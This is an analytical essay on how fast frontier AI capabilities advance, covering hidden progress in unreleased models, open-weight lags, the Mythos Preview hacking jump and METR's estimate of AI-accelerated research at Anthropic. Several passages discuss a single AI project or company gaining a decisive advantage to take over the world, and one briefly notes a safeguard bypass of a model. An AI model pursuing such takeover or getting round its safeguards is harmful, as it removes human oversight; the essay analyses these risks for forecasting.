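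Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power, but they took years to become cheap for that power, as production grew. The United States had about 300 of them in 1950 and over 18,000 in 1960. This slower rise in value for money broadly fits AI Impacts' argument.

The work behind the first bomb was also less sudden than the explosion. The project spent more than 80% of its money on producing enriched uranium and plutonium. Its factories made tiny amounts at first and eventually kilograms. Somebody with access to their records could have estimated when there would be enough for a weapon, but the public and most governments had no access, so the bomb came without warning for them.

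Christiano thought it was no accident that the United States built nuclear weapons first. By his rough figures, the country accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of that share. Its competitors Germany, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union had all looked into nuclear weapons, but none of them could or would spend as much during the war.

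Yudkowsky complained that one can make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual by choosing a measure such as destruction per dollar. The right measure depends on what one wants to know. Destruction per dollar is useful to a ministry deciding which weapons to buy, and on that measure competition did smooth the change. But it is a poor measure of the danger to a city that a single aircraft could now destroy. A government that can afford a weapon nobody else has becomes more powerful as soon as the weapon works, even if it is poor value for money.

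## Secrecy, leads and withheld models

The atomic bomb surprised most of the world because very few people could see the work behind it. AI companies can also hide their progress, so two kinds of event can look the same from outside, even though either can happen without the other. A frontier jump is a sudden, large improvement in the best AI system anywhere, while a visible jump is a sudden, large improvement in the best system that rivals or the public can see.

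### How steady progress turns into a visible jump

Suppose a company improves its best model by one point a month on some index and normally releases a new version every three months. After a release in month 3, it withholds its newer models until month 12.

| Month | Best model inside the company | Best model the public can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 103 |
| 6 | 106 | 103 |
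| 9 | 109 | 103 |
| 12 | 112 | 112 |

Progress inside the company has been gradual, but its customers gain nine points in a day, three times the usual step. By AI Impacts' method this isn't a jump, because nine points equal nine months of progress at the old rate and nine months have passed.

If the company also speeds up in secret, to two points a month after month 3, the release in month 12 brings 18 points, nine months ahead of the old trend. Outsiders might think the company had made a breakthrough shortly before the release, when it had been working at the faster pace since month 3.

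Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models in 2026 could conclude that they took one step up, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this explanation doesn't fit the company's unreleased models, which point to a more general acceleration.

Secrecy can also hide a real jump. If a discovery added nine points in a week, the company could release the gain three points at a time, every three months, and the public would see an ordinary trend. So a smooth public record is weaker evidence against sudden jumps at the frontier than it seems.

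Rivals limit how far the two can drift apart. Suppose a second company is three months behind the first and releases a new model every month. By month 12 the public can already use a 109-point model, so the first company's release adds only three points. A company can surprise the public only by about as much as its lead over the next developer that releases its models promptly. (A lead here means the time a follower needs to match what the most advanced developer can already do.)

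### Kokotajlo's argument

A long lead could also make one company very powerful. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a chance of 30% or more that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world if it chose to.

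Kokotajlo noted that the best war fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that fighter planes could have defeated those of 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. He inferred that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points since the Industrial Revolution. If progress runs ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and at a hundred times as fast, about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

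People often objected that, to pull ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a model in which each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of ten rivals has 50 that nobody else knows. The rivals together hold five times as many secrets as the leader, but each can use only 1,050 innovations, while the leader can use 1,100. If knowing more helps a project discover more, the leader pulls further ahead.

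This requires the leader to keep its secrets for years. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little in a faster world, since companies would still be made up of people working in much the same way. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. Kokotajlo also thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a project without it selling what it discovered. He imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet", using public research while keeping their own secret.

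Rivals might unite against such a company and shut it out of their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people who talk face to face. That seems doubtful now that progress depends so heavily on chips, because governments that control the chip supply could slow a leader down. But a company that owned most of the chips could also pull ahead without any secret ideas.

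### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later found a serious flaw that his critics had missed, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two are related roughly as follows:

lead in years = ideas the follower still lacks ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

If the follower lacks 300 of the leader's ideas and gains 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets keep the leader less than four months ahead. The lead needed to dominate the world also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

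Kokotajlo compares the leader and the follower to two identical cars joining a motorway. If both accelerate under their own power, the car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead, even though the distance between them grows. But if 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the lead shrinks to much less than three seconds.

Whether the leader gains a decisive advantage depends on how much of its progress it produces itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, since it might gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and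 activism.

The correction is convincing where most ideas are public, but AI developers have become more secretive. In November 2026 Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version of METR's report on its research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the causes of the company's speedup were commercially sensitive and that revealing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is close to the hoarding Kokotajlo described. As more developers do it, public research speeds everyone up less, and leads in time should be easier to keep.

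### What lengthens and shortens a lead

Compute is harder to copy than an idea. A rival that learns a training trick can try it within days, but may need years to obtain chips and a data centre. Compute also lets a developer get more out of its own models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users, and so can do much more with the same model.

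Kokotajlo lists further advantages that success brings: the leading project attracts talent and investment more easily, its customers supply it with data, and it can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out.

A developer that sells access to its best model shows rivals what is possible and often gives them material to copy. If it withholds the model, it loses revenue, and a competitor that sells access may end up with more money for chips. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. Knowing that a method works helps a rival even without the details, because the rival can then stop working on alternatives.

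Distillation is the most direct form of copying short of stealing a model's weights. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities through experiments. But it works only if the follower can get answers from the stronger model, and a model that only imitates another is unlikely to go far beyond it.

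Developers try to prevent distillation. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from users. According to mythos.one, a website about Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 passes requests that look like distillation to an older and weaker model.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one US official saw this as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American developers could lengthen their leads considerably by withholding their best models from the public, but if the other two are right, followers would catch up almost as quickly without distillation.

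DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gives some support to the latter view. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, to reason by rewarding correct answers, without first having it imitate worked examples. Distillation may have helped with the underlying language model, but it wasn't the only way to get a model to reason.

### How long leads last

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on 20 January 2025. R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores, so *How far behind are open models?* counts a gap of 4.3 months.

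The two releases were four months apart, a short lead for what was then the most important new training method in years. But OpenAI must have had the method before September. It had also presented o3, its next major reasoning model, in December 2024, before R1 caught up with the model released in September.

Several organisations have since measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates for different abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a leading Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

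| Published | Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | General, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| 2026 | General, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| July 2026 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
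| July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The private tests are probably more reliable than the public ones, because developers can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, and so make a model look better than it is. The lag may be longer still in real work, since the large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. But the private tests may also overstate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

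All these figures measure the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, not how long it will take to match today's best. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind because it scored 51 on an index of general ability, the same as GPT-5.4, although Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 by then.

Open-weight developers may need much longer than the four-month lag in the table to reach the level of the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average difference at eight points on its capabilities index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If open-weight developers improved at that pace, they would need over eight months to catch up to that level.

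Kokotajlo's correction implies that leads should shrink as general progress speeds up, but the evidence is mixed. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open models and the frontier was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, even though frontier progress has sped up. This could mean that the leading developers now make more of their progress themselves and share less of it. In hacking, however, AISI found that the lag had fallen from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

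Leads over other closed developers can be shorter than any of these. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. When CAISI later compared them directly, Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks (57% against 41%). GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of difficult hacking challenges (71% against 66%), and the two were close on most tests in other fields.

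Sixteen days is far too short for OpenAI to have copied Mythos Preview. The two companies had been working in parallel, with similar methods and a great deal of compute each. A lead can therefore be short without leaks or distillation, and a company that stopped both might still have a rival close behind.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. It announced the model six weeks later but gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and attackers could have used the same ability.

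Anthropic restricted access to the model voluntarily, noting that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, didn't require it to. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released leading models. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so some of Anthropic's strongest competitors could use a model that the public couldn't.

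The delay gave software companies time to repair flaws before attackers could find them with similar tools, so its value depended on Anthropic's lead. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* reports that Anthropic expected other laboratories to need 6 to 18 months to reach comparable hacking ability. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was already comparable on some hacking tasks after 16 days but well behind on others.

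GPT-5.5 didn't completely end the preparation period, because a closed developer can watch for misuse and block users. Nobody can do that once people have downloaded an open-weight model. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, and by its figures that would usually be several months.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards, and only approved organisations could use Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

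According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the government acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic objected that other models on the market could do the same things.

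On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month. Fable 5, which the public had been without for 19 days, was back on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Because of this withdrawal, someone who tracked only public models would have seen frontier capability fall in June and jump in July. The Commerce Department caused both changes, while the capability of Anthropic's best model stayed the same.

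### The models METR saw

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw results for models that the company hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three of them by code name: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, which finished in August or September; and Model 4, which finished in September or October. Model 2 had therefore existed for about three months or longer by the time METR finished.

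Withheld models are the clearest recent evidence of a gap between the frontier and what the public can see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed of progress was higher than the company's published estimate because METR included new, unreleased models. A trend that leaves out such models will be somewhat out of date and will miss a recent change of pace.

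Anthropic may not have been deliberately holding all three back, since developers need time to test a model, train it to behave well and arrange enough chips to serve it. Mythos Preview had also spent six weeks inside the company before the announcement. But staff can use a model for research and programming before its release, so a delay gives the developer benefits that the public and competitors don't yet have.

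### Did rivalry shorten the delays?

Competition clearly shortened the public's wait for a model of roughly Mythos Preview's level. Counting from 7 April, people outside Anthropic's group of partners waited just over two weeks for GPT-5.5. Without it, they would have waited nine weeks, until Fable 5 appeared on 9 June. It is less clear whether OpenAI's release also led Anthropic to release Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic had said in April that it was developing safeguards for a wider release, so it may have kept to its own schedule.

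Competition may also have led the government to lift its restriction sooner. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible, since blocking one company's model does little for security if attackers can switch to another. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and that agreement alone could explain the reversal.

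Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that on 26 June another developer also limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The developer was OpenAI, which was releasing GPT-5.6. If one authority can delay all the leading companies, competition between them no longer guarantees that the public will soon see what the best models can do. Only developers outside that authority's control can then give the public comparable models, and theirs are usually months behind.

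Rivalry also lengthened the delays in some ways. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If the report is true, fear of a foreign rival was part of the reason everyone lost access to the models. McCandlish's explanation for the missing parts of METR's report also mentions competitors, but it concerns research methods rather than the release of models.

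Competition seems to encourage companies to release models quickly but keep their training methods secret. A company earns money by selling a strong model before its rivals have one, but it earns nothing by explaining how it trained the model, and the explanation would help rivals catch up. The public may therefore see new abilities fairly soon after they are developed but have little warning of the next ones, because the research needed to predict them is secret.

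A company's lead also limits how long it can hold back on its own. If Anthropic had stopped alone in February 2026 with Mythos Preview, OpenAI would have reached roughly the same level within two months. In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei called on all the leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported this, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

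Kokotajlo now favours openness as a way out of this. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with others, has the United States and China become highly transparent about AI research to avoid a race. Governments could then see a visible jump coming while the models were still in the laboratory. The same openness could make it easier for followers to copy the leader, so leads would probably shorten too.

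## The model jumps of 2024 to 2026 and their causes

The first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, look like jumps. Both scored above the earlier trend, but people disagree about why. A new method, a larger model and AI that helps with research can all cause the same departure from the trend, and only the last is self-improvement.

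### Turning many benchmarks into one score

Models master a single benchmark too soon for it to show a change of pace over several years, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

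C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test that Ho and colleagues used to fix the scale (D = 0, α = 1), the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical harder test with D = 2.5 and α = 4, the same difference in capability raises the predicted score from 3% to 65%.

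Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all these scores together. This could place two models on the same scale even if they had no benchmark in common, as long as other models connected them. The calculation doesn't use dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend in capability over time, whether a straight line or a bend.

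The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To interpret the scores, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. By their fit, the 20 points between those two models correspond to tasks about 22 times as long, so each point adds roughly 17% to task length.

A single index score also hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's models did the reverse. A developer that concentrates on what most benchmarks test will therefore rise faster on the index than one that works on something else.

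### How Epoch AI tested for a break

Almost any set of points looks as if it bends somewhere, so a curve that fits past data well proves little. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested how well different curves predicted data they hadn't seen. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's task length, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It then tried eight curves on each, where y is capability and t is time:

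| Curve | Formula | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
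| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

For ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for later ones. They then added the next model and repeated the test. Before comparing the curves, they chose the average error over the following six months as the main measure. They also left out single models to check whether the curves' ranking depended on any one of them.

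Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the old trend line and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study provides strong evidence that progress sped up but doesn't establish the exact shape of the trend since then.

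Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration and was best predicted by a single straight line. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools, unlike in the conditions developers usually train them for. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a break in the trend.

### The size and cause of the reasoning jump

Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough estimate of the one-off part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led since June 2024 with 130 points, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September. Models without reasoning were gaining about six points a year, so the method that AI Impacts uses for historical jumps gives

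6.6 ÷ 6 − 0.23 years elapsed = 0.88 years

This is a jump of 10 to 11 months. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini's score is wide, and its two ends correspond to jumps of about 3 and 13 months.

The faster trend mattered more than the jump. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year instead of six, so every year they gained another eight points on the old trend, which is more than they gained from the jump itself.

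The cause was mostly a new training method, in which developers rewarded models for reasoning their way to correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is a loose label, because within the same few months developers also began to use more compute on each answer and much more reinforcement learning (training by reward). None of these changes required AI to do AI research, and coding agents were still too weak in 2024 to have contributed much. The reasoning models are therefore the clearest recent case of faster progress without self-improvement.

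### Why checkable tasks may exaggerate the change

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics problems. Because computers can check the answers, developers can train models on huge numbers of these problems and test makers can score them cheaply. The tests therefore concentrate on the work that the new training method improves most. If a model got much better at proofs and code but its judgment of business plans improved no faster than before, the index would mostly reflect the first improvement.

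Naam makes a stronger version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found that the tasks models could handle in real research were much shorter than benchmarks imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. The acceleration on benchmarks may still have been real, but these results suggest that less of it reached ordinary work.

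### The Olympiad bet

To test their views against each other in their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something they would predict differently. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students. In February 2022, Christiano restated the question as whether an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a less than 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

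At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold but took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model and an OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the main prediction, though neither model solved the hardest problem, which Christiano had doubted an AI would do.

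Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal about twice as likely as Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule, the result doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (very sudden) takeoff from about 30% to about 50%. Doubling the odds raises 30% to 46%, which is close to his figure.

The bet tested how fast AI would get good at mathematics, and only indirectly whether progress would come in a jump. DeepMind had built a slightly worse system a year before AI reached gold-medal level, as Christiano's general argument predicts. Someone who expected steady but much faster progress would also have won the bet. The result therefore counts against Christiano's forecast more than against his belief in smooth progress, although missing a trend in a field with so much data reflects badly on a forecaster who expects trends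 to continue.

### How large was the Mythos Preview jump?

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview on its own version of the index, AECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of models that set a new company record, and divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

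The result depends heavily on where the break between the lines is placed. Anthropic tried three places and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The line after the February break covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, so the ratio of 4.3 is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic was improving.

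That score was uncertain. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the results for Mythos Preview varied a lot. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to give the model a precise score.

A distance from the trend is easier to interpret than a ratio of slopes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, gives figures from which one can work this out. A lead of 5.8 points over a trend of 13.6 points a year is

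5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

In hacking, the lead was somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks in the same way as ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who found the two models equally good had often tested an early version of Mythos Preview or used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum.

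These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but part of this increase came from spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running them. In curl, a widely used program that earlier AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw.

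### Months against decades

Five months is far below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for substantial jumps in the history of technology. But that threshold is almost impossible to reach in a field moving this fast, because the method measures each advance against the earlier pace. Ten years of progress at the recent rate would be 140 ECI points, and the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24.

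A jump of a few months can still have large effects. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in late 2026, a model five months ahead of schedule can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long. Open-weight models also usually trail the best closed ones by about five months. A single advance of that size could double a developer's lead or remove it, and take away most of the time software companies expected to have for repairs. Anthropic withheld the model from the public in response to a problem on this scale.

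A fast takeoff would require many such jumps in a row, and they would then look like a faster trend. So it matters what caused this jump and whether that cause is still operating.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic concluded in April, for four reasons, that the gains came from human research and that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They said that the AI models available at the time had given them little help. Anthropic considered the details sensitive and didn't publish them, so outsiders can't check their account.

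Anthropic also pointed out that a new model's score reflects the tools its developers had while building it, so anything Mythos Preview contributed to research would show up only in later models.

Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. However, research also needs compute for experiments, and faster programming doesn't speed those up. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise by roughly another factor of ten to double overall progress. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that implies

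speed of progress = productivity^0.19

because 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold rise in productivity then speeds up progress by only about 30%.

The last reason was that early reports of great discoveries by Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when Anthropic looked into them. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it mainly checked the positive reports, which could have biased the result.

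These arguments make a reasonable case about the models built up to early 2026, but they are weaker as a forecast. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### METR's assessment

Seven months later METR, an outside group, reached a different conclusion about a later period. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

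METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year of growth at that rate put the company almost eleven months ahead of the earlier trend. Infobae reported that Anthropic's own latest published figure was 1.7. METR judged that overall progress on well-specified tasks had also roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

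Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The size of the speedup depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. A recent rate of 29 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier rate of about 15. If 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal rate was 20, the ratio falls to 1.45. METR lists this possibility and AECI's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate might be too high. But according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR also warns that AECI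 has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates seem to have risen further recently.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing and presumably kept producing gains, but it would have had to grow faster than before to explain why the gains sped up.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI mainly assisted human researchers, who still directed the work. Anthropic's McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote, in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, that "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

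Since Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, the public has to take much of this on trust. METR says that even those who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. The result carries some extra weight because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not predicted a substantial acceleration. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected research to run only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

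### How the April and November findings fit together

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they describe different months. Anthropic explained a model it had built by February 2026. METR judged the pace in October and thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview since February, and by autumn they had stronger models. AI's share of the speedup could have been small at first and large by the end of the year.

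The two also asked different questions. Anthropic's threshold was that AI alone doubles the pace of progress. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the earlier rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the earlier rate

That is still below two, but the ends of METR's confidence interval give about 1.4 and 2.4, so AI may already have passed the threshold. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed it by mid-July.

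Anthropic was more definite in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it wrote in August that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put the figure just below two and said the true one could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration overall. This makes it harder to accept the April attribution on the company's word alone, although the August report concerned later models.

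Staff surveys can't settle the question, partly because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Under the formula implied by Anthropic's April estimate, that would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to METR's figure for AI's contribution. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

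Counts of code are more objective but no easier to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, if code quality hadn't fallen. Some of his colleagues disagree. By the April formula, a twofold gain in productivity would speed up progress by only about 14%, so the code figures alone don't explain a doubling of the pace of progress.

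### Separating insight, scale and feedback

The best rival explanation is that Anthropic went through the same change as OpenAI, but later. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in the best ECI scores came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, OpenAI should have sped up twice. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's change came from large-scale reasoning training, which would make it another case of a better method.

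Epoch AI's public scores make the pattern visible:

| Developer | Models compared | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 |
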